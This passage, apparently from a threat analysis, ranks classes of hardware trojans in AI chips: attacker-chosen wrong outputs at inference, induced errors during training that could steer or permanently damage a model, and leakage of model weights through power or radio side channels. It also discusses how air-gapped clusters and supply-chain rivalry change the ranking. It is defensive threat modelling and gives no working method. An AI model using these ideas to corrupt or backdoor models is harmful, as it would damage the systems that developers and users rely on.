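4. **Chosen wrong answers during inference.** These could be valuable and hard to notice, but the attacker has to know the model and usually to alter it.
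5. **General errors during training.** They could pass for natural faults, but small ones seem to do little harm, and operators can undo large ones.
6. **Leakage of whole models through power draw or radio.** The channel is too slow.

The first two classes rank close together, and a trojan in a security processor could belong to both. The ranking also depends heavily on the assumptions. In a cluster with no outside connection, the first two classes lose most of their value to an attacker, and trojans that can shut the chip down without outside contact rank first. They also rank first for a government whose only supplier is in a rival country. For a chip built to run one known model, trojans that produce wrong answers chosen by the attacker would probably rank first.

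The fifth place is the least certain. This class would rank much higher if an experiment showed that a trojan could steer training with small errors that all push in one direction, because such a trojan could permanently damage a model without any outside contact.
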